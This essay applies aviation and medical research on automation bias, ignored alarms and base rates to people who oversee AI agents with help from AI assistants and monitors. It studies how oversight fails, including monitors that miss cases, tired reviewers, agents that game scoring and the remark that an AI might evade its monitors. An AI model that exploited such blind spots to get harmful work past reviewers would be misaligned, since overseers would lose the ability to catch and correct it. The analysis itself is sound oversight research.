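# What failures of decision support in aviation and medicine teach about AI-assisted human oversight of AI

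## What does it mean to oversee an AI with help from another AI?

In AI-assisted oversight, a person uses one AI system to help judge the work or conduct of another. The person is the overseer, and the system being judged is the overseen AI. The overseer can accept the work, reject it or stop the overseen AI. Researchers call the field scalable oversight or amplified oversight. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) describes the field's aim as amplifying people's ability to oversee AI systems, even when those systems surpass them.

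Pilots and doctors have worked with machine advice for decades. A cockpit alert warns of a nearby aircraft, or a program marks a suspicious shadow on a scan, and a person decides what to do. An automated system that gives a person information or advice for a decision is called an aid. Psychologists and accident investigators have long documented how people and aids go wrong together. Much of this record looks relevant to AI oversight, where a person also decides largely from what a machine reports, but how much of it carries over is less certain. For example, the guide *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) bases its warning about code reviewers under time pressure on an experiment in pathology. It bases its argument about fading skills on a 1983 paper about industrial automation, and it labels applying that paper to code review an analogy.

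### Why a reviewer cannot redo the work

The obvious way to check a piece of work is to do it again and compare the results. This is fine for short tasks, but for long ones it takes as much work as doing the task without the AI.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures the length of the tasks they can complete. Its 50% time horizon is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, at which it expects a model to succeed half the time. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), puts the best public models at up to about 27 hours, or more than three working days, on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, professionals with about five years' experience on average attempt most of the tasks, and METR takes the geometric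 mean of their successful times as the length of each task. It then fits a logistic curve to a model's successes and failures against task length, and the time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%. An agent typically finishes the tasks it can do several times faster than a person would, so work can pile up much more quickly than people could reproduce it.

The exact figure is uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked METR's analysis in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that a systematic error as large as the spread between human testers would move a model's horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A 27-hour horizon could therefore be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours. The testers also had no background on the tasks, and someone who already knew the project would probably need less time. But even 12 hours is far more than a reviewer can give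 to one item in a queue.

A model also fails half the time on tasks at its 50% horizon, and someone has to find out which ones it failed. Rerunning the agent doesn't reliably reveal this. METR gives the example of an agent built on GPT-5, an older model with a horizon of a little over two hours, which failed every time on about a third of the tasks near that length. Having people redo the tasks works but is expensive. The essay *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that two human attempts at each of fifty 32-hour tasks would take more than 3,200 specialist hours and easily cost over a million dollars.

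An overseer can use a program to check some answers, but much real work has no such check. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the daily work of the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard the group sets for its employees. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The tasks without an automatic check are the ones that most need a human judge, and an AI that helps with the judging may also be weakest on them.

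### Assistant, monitor and debate

An assistant is an AI that helps the overseer with the case at hand, for example by summarising, criticising or rating the work. One example is the fact-checking assistant that Jain and colleagues built. It splits a sentence from another AI's answer into separate claims, searches the web for evidence on each, picks out quotations, reasons about them and gives a rating. The overseer sees the sentence with some or all of this material, and can also do her own research before deciding whether the sentence is accurate.

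A monitor watches the overseen AI and flags conduct for human attention. The overseer sees mostly what the monitor flags, and decides whether to investigate, intervene or do nothing. METR uses this arrangement in its own testing. Language models and keyword searches pick out runs in which an agent may have gamed the scoring instead of doing the task, people flag others by hand, and several human reviewers then check the flagged runs and settle the scores. Timing matters more for a monitor than for an assistant. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, modelled a generic AI company from public documents and noted that both Anthropic and OpenAI describe monitoring internal agents after a session ends. A reviewer may therefore see a risk score only after the code has been merged.

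In a debate, two AIs argue for opposite answers, and a judge reads both sides and decides which answer is right. The hope is that a judge who could not find a flaw alone can recognise it when the opposing AI points it out. But Jain and colleagues, in a review of earlier experiments, report that debate has helped only where the debaters know something the judge does not.

The overseer can miss different things under each arrangement. With an assistant, she still opens every case, though its advice may influence how she reads it. With a monitor, she may never see the cases it doesn't flag. In a debate, she sees the whole dispute but may miss a fact that neither side raises. Companies can also combine these arrangements. For example, a risk rating beside a code change is an assistant's advice, but it becomes a monitor's flag if reviewers open only the changes with high ratings.

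### The control loop

Safety engineering can describe all of this compactly with an accident model that Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), based on systems theory. In *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems*, she wanted explanations of accidents that go beyond assigning blame. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives practical directions for System-Theoretic Process Analysis, the method that grew out of the model.

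The basic unit is a loop in which a controller takes control actions to affect a controlled process and receives feedback about it. In introductory slides by Thomas (2020), the controller uses this feedback and other information to form a process model, meaning its beliefs about the state of the process, and chooses its next action based on those beliefs. The controller may be a person or software. According to lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare, accidents often occur when the process model is wrong. The notes list four kinds of unsafe control: failing to give a command that safety requires, giving an unsafe command, giving a potentially safe one too early or too late, and stopping it too soon or applying it too long.

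A crash in South Carolina in September 2008 shows how the control loop can fail when the feedback is wrong. The pilots of a Learjet 60 rejected a takeoff after a tyre exploded, and the explosion damaged sensors on the landing gear. The aircraft's computer then received signals indicating that the aircraft was in flight, which made its process model false. It ignored the pilots' commands for reverse thrust and increased thrust instead, and the aircraft was destroyed. Thomas cautions that many factors played a part, but his main observation is that the control system operated exactly as its designers intended.

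| Part of the loop | In a cockpit | In AI oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Controller | Pilot | Overseer |
| Process model | Pilot's beliefs about height, speed and autopilot mode | Overseer's beliefs about what the AI has done |
| Control action | Moving the controls, changing the autopilot's settings | Accepting, rejecting, stopping |
| Controlled process | Aircraft | Overseen AI and its work |
| Feedback through the machine | Cockpit display | Assistant's summary, criticism or rating |
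| Feedback from elsewhere | View from the window, an instrument on a separate sensor | The work itself, a test that somebody else wrote |

In both columns the controller acts on beliefs, most of which come through a machine. The control loops are also nested in the same way. Carlucci and colleagues treat a coding agent as both a process that the engineer controls and a controller of the company's code. Similarly, a pilot flying on autopilot supervises a system that is itself steering.

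However, an overseer gets a different kind of feedback from a pilot. An altimeter converts air pressure into a height, and a pilot can settle most doubts about it by checking a second altimeter with its own sensor. An AI assistant gives an opinion on work that the overseer could in principle read herself. The overseen AI may even write part of the feedback on its own performance. In the coding case, the agent submits an explanation with its code, and Carlucci and colleagues expect a reviewer who reads the explanation first to confirm the stated intent instead of evaluating the code independently. They inferred this from how the parts of the system connect and did not observe reviewers at work. An AI might also adapt its behaviour to evade its monitors, which no aircraft does. And a pilot in clear weather can usually land after a display fails, but an overseer with 27 hours' worth of work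 to review may have no comparable fallback.

### Three ways the loop fails

Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice instead of looking for and weighing evidence oneself. In terms of the loop, the controller adds the aid's output to their process model without checking it. For example, a radiologist sees that the detection software has marked nothing on a scan and moves on without searching the left lung.

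Independent feedback is information about the thing under control that does not pass through the aid or share its sources of error. Without it, even a careful controller can have nothing to check the aid against. For example, a reviewer who doubts an AI's summary of a program might ask the same model to check it and get the same misreading of the same file. Errors that two checkers tend to make on the same cases are called correlated errors.

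Authority ambiguity is uncertainty about whose judgment prevails when a human and a machine, or two machines, disagree. Both then act as controllers of the same process. Suppose a monitor halts an agent's job overnight. The engineer on call restarts it because she thinks the halt is a suggestion, but her manager meant it as an order.

An accident can involve more than one of these problems. The Learjet's pilots and its computer were both controlling the thrust, and the computer had no reliable feedback to check the damaged sensors against.

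### A thousand code changes

Suppose a software company lets an AI agent write large changes to its code, and a human reviewer must approve or reject each one. For each change, an AI assistant gives her a summary and a risk rating, and flags the change if the rating is high. Out of 1,000 changes, 50 are harmful; for example, they might open a security hole or corrupt customers' data. The assistant flags 40 of these, along with 30 harmless changes. If each change represents 27 hours of skilled work, redoing them all would take 27,000 hours, or more than thirteen years for one full-time engineer.

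| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Harmless | 30 | 920 | 950 |
| Total | 70 | 930 | 1,000 |

If the reviewer always follows the assistant, she rejects the 70 flagged changes and approves the other 930. She approves 10 harmful changes. These are omission errors, in which a person misses a problem because the aid did not flag it. She also rejects 30 harmless changes. These are commission errors, in which a person acts on wrong advice from the aid. She correctly rejects 40 changes and correctly approves 920, so she is right in 960 cases, an accuracy of 96%. The accuracy an overseer would reach by always accepting the AI's answer is called the deference baseline. A reviewer who only matches it adds nothing to what the company could get from the assistant alone.

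Omission and commission errors are harder to tell apart here than in a cockpit. A warning light that stays dark gives no explicit advice, but the assistant writes a summary of every change. A summary that presents a harmful change as routine is wrong advice, so approving the change because of it could be called a commission error. Classifying errors by whether the assistant flagged the change keeps the counting simple.

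If she instead reads the 70 flagged changes herself, she correctly clears 20 of the 30 false alarms but also talks herself into approving 5 of the 40 harmful changes. Her errors fall from 40 to 25, and her accuracy rises to 97.5%, above the deference baseline. Yet 15 harmful changes now reach the company's code instead of 10. Avoiding 20 needless rejections is worth 5 more harmful approvals only if a harmful change is less than four times as bad as a needless rejection, which seems unlikely for a security hole. Accuracy is a poor measure of this problem because harmful changes are so rare that someone who approved everything unread would score 95%.

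Over-reliance means following the assistant's advice when it is wrong. She does this on 20 of the 40 changes it gets wrong (10 misses and 30 false alarms). Under-reliance means ignoring the advice when it is right, which she does on 5 of the other 960 changes. She has spent none of her extra effort on the unflagged changes. About one in 93 of those is harmful, so she would have to read many harmless ones to find a harmful one.

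In Jain and colleagues' experiments, the deference baseline was already high. Their AI rater judged 87.7% of 1,918 sentences correctly, while people without assistance averaged 75.1%. An assistant that raised those people to 85% would have helped them a great deal, but they would still have done worse than if they had taken the AI's answer every time. The researchers could make this comparison because they had reliable answers for all the sentences. A company doesn't have such answers, and it will not learn about the 10 missed changes until somebody examines unflagged code or something breaks.

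Many code changes written by AI agents receive no human review, according to repository studies cited in *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026). *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) examined what happens when people do review them, following 400 repeat reviewers through 11,429 reviews. As the reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and their inline comments fell by 22%. The changes had not become smaller, and approval of human-written changes in the same repositories fell over the same period, so a general loosening of standards is a poor explanation. The study attributes the pattern to habituation under a growing workload, which may well be right. But reviewers who had correctly learned to trust a good agent would also approve more and comment less. Distinguishing between the two explanations would require a record of which approved changes later proved harmful.

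## Why do trained pilots and doctors follow a wrong aid?

Experimenters can tell when a person's trust in a machine is misplaced, because they plant the machine's errors themselves.

The best-known experiment of this kind used 80 undergraduates and a simple flight simulator. Linda Skitka, a psychologist at the University of Illinois at Chicago, ran it with Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick and published it with them in 1999. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes the task. Each student used a joystick to keep an aircraft symbol lined up with a moving target, which took constant attention. The student also had to press the correct button whenever the aircraft passed a marker on a map or a gauge moved into its red zone. Half the students did this alone, and the other half had an aid that announced events and told them how to respond.

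The students faced 100 events over about 67 minutes. The aid gave no instruction on six of them and a wrong one on another six. The experimenters had told the students that the aid could fail in both ways, and that the gauges and the map were always right. Everything was on one screen, so checking the aid took little more than a glance.

Students with the aid missed 41% of the six events it did not flag, while students without it missed 3%. Those with the aid also followed its six wrong instructions 65% of the time, and nearly a quarter of these students followed all six.

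The aid still helped overall. Students who had it responded correctly to 88.7 events on average, against 83.7 for those who didn't. They got about 11 more events right where the aid was right and about 6 fewer where it was wrong. Whether the gain outweighs the loss depends on how serious each missed event is, and the experiment counted them all equally. But someone who simply obeyed the aid would have scored 88, so the students did less than one event better on average, even though they also had perfectly accurate instruments.

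### Pilots and the false engine fire

Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation Bias* (1998), tested professional pilots, who may be less careless than undergraduates earning course credit. The pilots flew "glass cockpits", in which computer screens replace most of the dials. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco, during which the crew-alerting display showed a warning of an engine fire that did not exist. Almost all the pilots shut down the engine, although the researchers had reminded them beforehand of five other signs of an engine fire. In a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

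The pilots' own answers contradict the defence that acting on weak evidence was sensible because a real fire is much worse than a needless shutdown. A stronger objection is that the scenario had no comparison group, so an old-fashioned fire bell might have had the same effect. Aviation Today mentions a separate study that comes closer to a comparison. In that study, 25% of pilots with paper checklists shut down an engine, compared with 75% of crews whose equipment sensed the problem automatically.

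Mosier's team also tried making pilots accountable for their performance, which had no significant effect. Pilots who already felt accountable did double-check more and make fewer errors, but this came from an analysis after the fact, and careful pilots may simply be more likely to report feeling accountable. The pilots also tended to "remember" seeing expected signs that had not been there. This is a problem for anyone who audits AI oversight by asking reviewers what they checked. A reviewer may sincerely recall looking at the test results when she only read the assistant's summary, so a log of the files she opened would be better evidence.

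### Doctors and wrong suggestions

Dratsch and colleagues (2023) ran the clearest medical experiment. *Augmentation or erosion* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, describes the design. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms and assigned each a category from BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a suggested category, supposedly from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

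| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | Implied accuracy over the 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | about 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | about 64% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | about 71% |
| Always accepting the suggestion | 100% | 0% | 70% |

The last column averages the two rates, weighted by the 28 right and 12 wrong suggestions. By this measure, the inexperienced readers did worse than if they had accepted every suggestion, because they followed bad suggestions and also rejected about a fifth of the good ones. Only the very experienced readers matched the score they would have got by accepting everything. Experience helped a lot, but even these readers misjudged more than half of the cases where the suggestion was wrong.

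The fall from about 80% to 20% overstates the harm of bad advice. Both figures come from readings with a suggestion on the screen, so the gap includes both the help from good suggestions and the damage from bad ones. The radiologists would have misjudged some of those 12 mammograms without any suggestion. Sánchez also points out that no patient's care depended on the readings, and that the suggestions were wrong far more often than those of systems in clinical use. It's unclear which way the high error rate biases the result, since frequent mistakes gave the readers more chances to become suspicious.

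A smaller study that Sánchez reviews did include an unaided comparison, with ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service interpreting 60 examinations both with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers that the AI missed, the median reader caught 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. The additional misses are omission errors, like those Skitka's students made on events their aid didn't flag. The direction of the effect is the same, but ten readers and a test set deliberately full of errors can't give a reliable estimate of its size in practice.

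Language models give their advice in fluent prose, which could make wrong advice harder to spot. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) tested whether doctors with AI training would still follow wrong advice when using the model was optional. According to Sánchez, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy worked through six written cases. One group could consult a model's unaltered suggestions. The other could consult suggestions in which the researchers had planted clinically significant errors for three of the six cases, and this group reasoned less accurately. The training was not enough to prevent this, but the trial can't show whether it helped, because every participant had taken the course. A registration that appears to belong to this trial, *Trust or Verify*, lists the model as ChatGPT-4o, which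 is now well out of date. The model's age matters less here because the researchers wrote the errors themselves and were testing how doctors respond to them.

None of this shows how often doctors agree with a wrong suggestion because they saw it. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) measured this in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*. Thirteen family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. In some, the doctor saw an AI assistant's suggestions on a screen. In the rest, the assistant ran in the background and the doctor never saw its output. When the assistant was wrong, doctors gave the same wrong diagnosis 55.8% of the time if they could see its suggestion and 38.8% of the time if they could not.

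More than two thirds of the agreement therefore seems to come from the doctor and the machine making the same mistake separately, probably because the case was misleading. The remaining 17 percentage points may be automation bias, but the difference was not statistically significant. The assistant also raised the share of consultations in which one of the doctor's three diagnoses was right, from 62.3% to 74.6%. One of the researchers works for the company that makes the assistant. An experiment on AI oversight will also overstate automation bias if it only counts how often reviewers agree with a wrong assistant, because some code would mislead reviewers even without the assistant.

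Wrong advice also reaches patients outside experiments. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious-disease medicine, cites a study of electrocardiograms that a computer had wrongly read as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases and gave unnecessary drugs in 10%.

### How a good aid makes its own errors harder to catch

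The term "over-reliance" describes all of this but does not explain it. Alberdi (2009) warned that the term can misrepresent the causes and lead people to favour remedies, such as training, that address only some of them.

The most familiar explanation is that attention moves elsewhere. People use aids partly to free themselves for other tasks, and a busy pilot looks at the gauges less once a machine monitors them. The evidence from Skitka's simulator is mixed. If the aid had freed attention for the joystick task, students who had it should have tracked the target better, but they didn't, and they found the work just as difficult. Another experiment, *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, suggests that watching alerts and flying do compete for attention. As a traffic alert became more prone to false alarms, student pilots complied with it less and got better at the flying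 task.

Checking also takes effort. Skitka and her colleagues thought that most people take "the road of least cognitive effort", and following an aid takes less effort than checking it. In a later experiment she told one group of students that they must verify every instruction, but this did not significantly reduce how often they followed wrong ones, even though the correct reading was in view. The problem should be worse where checking is harder. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI in medical education, cites evidence that people defer more as advice becomes harder to corroborate. Checking an AI agent's work may take days, far longer than the glance Skitka's students needed.

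A reliable record makes it less worthwhile to pay this cost. Suppose the assistant is wrong on a fraction p of code changes, a check catches the error with probability d, an uncaught error costs L hours of repair, and a check takes c hours. Checking is worthwhile when

p × d × L > c

If an error wastes 100 hours and a half-hour check catches 70% of errors, then checking saves time on average when the assistant is wrong on 1% of changes (0.7 hours saved for 0.5 spent) but not when it is wrong on 0.5% (0.35 hours saved). So a reviewer who checks less as the assistant improves may be acting sensibly. But she spends the half hour herself while the company loses most of the 100 hours, so she has reason to stop checking sooner than the company would want. She also has to estimate the assistant's error rate from the errors she notices, and she notices fewer when she checks less.

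Students who used Skitka's aid followed it even though they underrated it on average. It announced 94% of events, but their average guess was 81%. This complicates the idea that people follow aids because they think too highly of them. Students who guessed that the aid gave more wrong instructions did follow fewer of them. But they answered after the flights, and a student who caught a wrong instruction would naturally both disobey it and remember it. Students who thought the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and the map made more errors of both kinds. This fits another of Skitka's suggestions, that people put in less effort when they share a job, even with a machine.

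Finally, people are bad at finding rare things, even when no automated aid is involved. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect. People who seldom find anything learn to give up sooner. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, in *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), asked people to look for tools in images cluttered with other objects. The searchers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, 16% when 10% did, and 30% when 1% did.

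The prevalence effect may account for part of Skitka's result. The experiment compared both groups on the same six events, but students without the aid had to spot an event for themselves about every 40 seconds, while students with it had to do so only about once in eleven minutes because the aid announced nearly all the others. People get worse at finding problems as those problems become rarer, so the more problems an aid catches, the worse people become at finding the ones it misses.

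If the software reviewer with 1,000 code changes read all 930 that her assistant did not flag, she would miss 3 of the 10 harmful ones at the miss rate Wolfe found for 1% prevalence. Reading code is very different from looking for a hammer in a picture, so the true figure could easily be higher or lower, but reading everything would not guarantee that she found all the harmful changes.

Skitka also proposed that people obey computers as figures of authority. A study that Sánchez cites casts doubt on this. Researchers gave physicians the same wrong advice, attributed either to an AI or to a human expert, and their accuracy fell by a similar amount in both cases. If physicians followed the advice mainly because they saw the computer as an authority, the AI label should have done more harm. This makes it less likely that overseers can avoid the problem just by remembering that their assistant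 is a program.

### Ignored alarms

People also ignore correct warnings from machines. Hospital prescribing software warns doctors about dangerous doses and drug interactions. In a 2006 review of the research, van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of these alerts. Many of the overrides were reasonable, since a specialist may prescribe a risky combination on purpose and see the same warning every time. But the doctor may then learn to dismiss alerts without reading them. This habit, called alarm fatigue, can make the doctor miss a new warning.

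The Epic Sepsis Model shows how poorly an alarm can perform without anyone noticing. The program warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and hundreds of American hospitals had deployed it before anybody evaluated it independently. Researchers then tested it on 38,455 hospitalisations. According to Sánchez, it caught 33% of the sepsis cases, and only 12% of its alerts were correct. It raised no alert for 83% of patients without sepsis, but because most patients did not have sepsis, false alerts for the other 17% far outnumbered the correct ones.

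These rates imply that about 66 in every 1,000 hospitalisations involved sepsis. The model flagged 22 of these, along with 159 of the other 934. A doctor who responded to every alert would find sepsis in about one in eight of the flagged patients. The absence of an alert was hardly more useful, because 44 of the 819 unflagged patients had sepsis, or 5.4%, compared with 6.6% of all patients. Clinicians saw one alert at a time rather than these totals, and Sánchez argues that nobody in that position can judge how well a model performs across a population.

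### The arithmetic of a monitor

The same problem is worse for a monitor of AI conduct, because seriously harmful actions are presumably much rarer than sepsis in a hospital. Suppose that 1 action in 1,000 is harmful, and that the monitor flags 95% of harmful actions and 2% of harmless ones. Out of 100,000 actions, it would flag 95 of the 100 harmful ones and 1,998 of the 99,900 harmless ones. The overseer would receive 2,093 flags, and only about 1 in 22 would be for a harmful action.

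Bayes' theorem gives the same answer for any number of actions. The probability that a flagged action is harmful is

(0.95 × 0.001) ÷ (0.95 × 0.001 + 0.02 × 0.999) ≈ 0.045

The first product is the share of all actions that are harmful and flagged, and the second is the share that are harmless and flagged. Changing one number at a time shows which ones matter.

| Harmful actions | Harmful actions flagged | Harmless actions flagged | Flags that are real |
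|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 95% | 2% | about 1 in 22 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100% | 2% | about 1 in 21 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 95% | 0.2% | about 1 in 3 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 95% | 2% | about 1 in 210 |

Cutting false alarms tenfold would greatly change what the overseer sees in her queue, while perfect detection would barely affect it. If developers make the overseen AI ten times safer without improving the monitor, nearly every flag will be a false alarm. At ten minutes each, the 2,093 flags in the first row would take about 350 hours to review. Someone who closed them all unread would be right more than 95% of the time, and a tired reviewer might gradually start doing this.

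The human can then become the weaker part of the system. Real cases make up 4.5% of the flagged queue, which is between the two lower rates in Wolfe's experiment. If the reviewer therefore dismissed 20% of the 95 real cases, she would miss 19, while the monitor missed only 5. Together they would catch 76 of the 100 harmful actions, although the company might still describe its monitoring as 95% effective.

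Unlike with the sepsis model, the absence of a flag from this monitor would be informative. Only 5 of the 97,907 unflagged actions are harmful, or about 1 in 20,000, so it would be reasonable to leave almost all of them unreviewed. But that depends on the 95% figure, which somebody has to measure on realistic cases, and it might not hold for an AI that tried to evade the monitor.

AI developers can cheaply run a second monitor on everything the first one flags, an option hospitals often lack. If the second monitor had the same error rates, it would pass on about 90 real cases and 40 false alarms, so more than two thirds of the flags that reach the overseer would be real. This works only if the two monitors err independently.

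### Aids that seem to do little harm

Experiments that plant errors show that people can follow bad advice, but they provide little evidence of how much harm a good aid does in ordinary use. Trials of real systems are more encouraging. In a Swedish trial that randomised 105,934 women, breast screening with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 with the standard reading by two radiologists, and cut the reading workload by 44%. If radiologists had become much worse at spotting what the AI missed, more cancers might have surfaced between screening rounds, but the rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. Some radiologists may still have followed the AI into mistakes, but its help outweighed any harm this did.

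Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, looked for automation bias in two hospitals in western China. In their trial, all patients except a control group talked to a chatbot before seeing a specialist, and the chatbot gave the specialist a report with a history, a preliminary diagnosis and suggested tests. The analysis covered 2,069 patients and 111 specialists. Consultations were 28.7% shorter for patients who used the chatbot on their own. The researchers also tested whether a classifier could identify which doctors' notes came from consultations with a chatbot report. It did little better than guessing, with an F1 score (a standard measure of classification accuracy) of 0.57. Separate comparisons of diagnoses, test orders and treatment plans found no significant differences.

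Tao and colleagues call this compelling evidence that the doctors were not directly adopting the chatbot's output. It is good evidence against wholesale copying but much weaker evidence about what the doctors did when the chatbot was wrong, because the test pooled all the cases. If the chatbot made a serious mistake in 4% of cases and doctors followed half of those, only 2% of the notes would change, and a classifier looking for broad differences between the groups could easily miss that. The specialists also spent an average of only 15 seconds on each report and then examined the patient themselves, whereas someone reviewing an AI agent's work may have only the report.

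## Does an AI assistant distort people's judgment of AI work?

The specialists in western China could examine the patient, but someone who reviews an AI's answer often has only the answer and a second AI's opinion of it.

OpenAI's CriticGPT (2024), a model that criticised code written by ChatGPT, was an early attempt to provide such a second opinion. According to Jain and colleagues, CriticGPT did better than individual people, but people working with it did no better than it did alone. This is a common result. A 2024 review by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, which Jain and colleagues cite, found that it is harder for people to add value when the AI is better at the task than they are.

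### Giving people the doubtful sentences

Jain and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, looked for a way to beat the deference baseline. They used 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's chatbot had given to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers had rated each sentence, and the study treated the majority rating as the truth. The researchers then recruited 475 people online, without selecting them for fact-checking skill, and asked them to research the sentences themselves.

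Several people rated each sentence, and taking their majority verdict raised human accuracy from 75.1% to 80.6%, against the AI rater's 87.7%. (The paper's appendix puts this figure at 84.7%, which is still below the AI.)

However, the AI rater was more accurate when its confidence was higher. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence, discarded badly formatted runs, and took the most common verdict. They measured confidence as the share of the remaining runs that gave this verdict. They therefore kept the AI's verdict where its confidence was above 62% and used the human majority verdict everywhere else.

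This left 280 sentences for people. The AI was right on 60.5% of them and the human majority on 71.3%. On the other 1,638 sentences, the AI was right about 92% of the time. The combination was right on 89.3% of all the sentences, 1.6 percentage points more than the AI alone, or about 30 more sentences.

Moving work between the AI and people helped because the sentences that were hardest for the AI were easier for people. The researchers chose the 62% cut-off because it was among the best for these sentences, and they had no separate set to test it on. The gain on new sentences would therefore probably be a little smaller.

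### Nine kinds of help

On the 280 doubtful sentences, the AI was less accurate than the people it was supposed to help. Jain and colleagues tested whether seeing its work could still help them. They assigned each new rater to one of ten groups, which averaged 72 people. One group worked unaided, and each of the others saw a different display of the AI's work.

One display showed only the results of the AI's web searches. Another added evidence, the quotations that the AI had picked out as most relevant. Other groups saw the AI's verdict alone, the verdict with a confidence score, the verdict with the evidence and the AI's reasoning, or all of these together. Two displays included reasoning or confidence but no verdict. The last showed one argument that the sentence was accurate and another that it was not.

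Only the search results with evidence raised overall accuracy significantly. Splitting the sentences by whether the AI's verdict was right shows why.

| What the raters saw | Raters correct when the AI was right | Raters correct when the AI was wrong | Raters correct on all 280 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
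| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |
| Always accepting the AI's verdict | 100% | 0% | 60.5% |

(The 45% is worked out from the other two figures in its row.)

The verdict with reasoning helped most when the AI was right and did the most harm when it was wrong, and the two effects nearly cancelled out. The evidence helped less when the AI was right but did no detectable harm when it was wrong.

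One likely reason is that the evidence can be sound even when the AI's verdict is wrong. A program checked that every quotation appeared word for word in the search results, so the AI could select a misleading passage but could not invent one. A rater who sees only the quotations also has to work out what they imply. If she sees the AI's reasoning and verdict too, she can just ask whether the argument sounds right, and a wrong argument may be convincing.

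On sentences the AI got wrong, showing raters its verdict alone did not significantly reduce their accuracy, but showing the verdict with either its reasoning or its confidence score did. The result for the confidence score is odd, because the score was low by design on these sentences. Raters saw the low score and still accepted wrong verdicts, making mistakes they would not have made alone. The researchers had also warned them in the tutorial and on the screen that the AI could be wrong.

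Paying people for accuracy didn't solve this either. In a further test, the researchers offered to double people's hourly pay if at least 80% of their ratings were correct. On the sentences the AI got wrong, unaided people's accuracy rose from 61.4% to 67.1%, but people who saw the AI's verdict and reasoning still did significantly worse than those without help. Similarly, Mosier's team found that making pilots accountable had no significant effect.

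### Why the best display depends on the cases

Showing overseers a verdict can still be worthwhile, because it can raise their overall accuracy even when they catch fewer of the AI's errors. Suppose the rates in the table held for 1,000 sentences, of which the AI judged 900 correctly. Raters who saw the verdict and reasoning would get about 774 of those 900 right, plus 45 of the other 100, for a total of 819. Raters who saw only the evidence would get 714 and 64, for a total of 778.

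At these rates, the verdict display produces the higher score whenever the AI is right more than about three quarters of the time. Jain and colleagues found that some fuller displays beat the evidence display on sentences where the AI was more confident. But in this example, accepting every verdict would score 900, so it wouldn't be worth employing either group to produce ratings. People improve the ratings only in cases where the AI is weak, and in those cases the verdict is most likely to mislead them.

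The 45 and the 64 matter most for an overseer whose job is to catch the AI's mistakes. A company that picked its display by overall accuracy would choose the one that made its reviewers worse at catching them.

The evidence result is less secure than it looks in the table. The researchers compared nine displays with the unaided group, and the best had a p-value of 0.023. If no display had an effect and the comparisons were independent, there would be roughly a one in five chance of at least one result that strong. The study also found no significant harm from showing evidence where the AI was wrong, but judging by the precision of its other comparisons, evidence could have lowered raters' accuracy by a few percentage points in those cases without the test detecting it.

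### What changed when the raters had practice

The researchers next collected more ratings with the evidence display so that they could use majority verdicts. On the 280 sentences, the majority was now right 84.5% of the time. Combining these verdicts with the AI's on the other sentences gave 91.3% accuracy, compared with 89.3% when the people in the combination were unaided and 87.7% for the AI alone. This is the study's main result, and one of the few cases in which people and an AI together beat an AI that was better than the people.

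But it isn't clear how much of the last two points came from the evidence. This round was open to everyone who had taken part before, so some raters had practised. A later wave shows how much practice could matter. Unaided people from the same pool judged 82.7% of all the sentences correctly, up from 75.1% in the first wave. On the 280 doubtful sentences, they individually scored 74.1%. The people behind the 91.3% result had individually scored 75.1% with the evidence in front of them, only one point more. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that practice may have contributed.

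In the later wave, the evidence display gave no significant benefit. The fullest display, which showed evidence, reasoning, a verdict and confidence, lowered accuracy on the doubtful sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%. Combining the AI's judgments with those of people who had no assistance still worked, reaching 90.3% accuracy.

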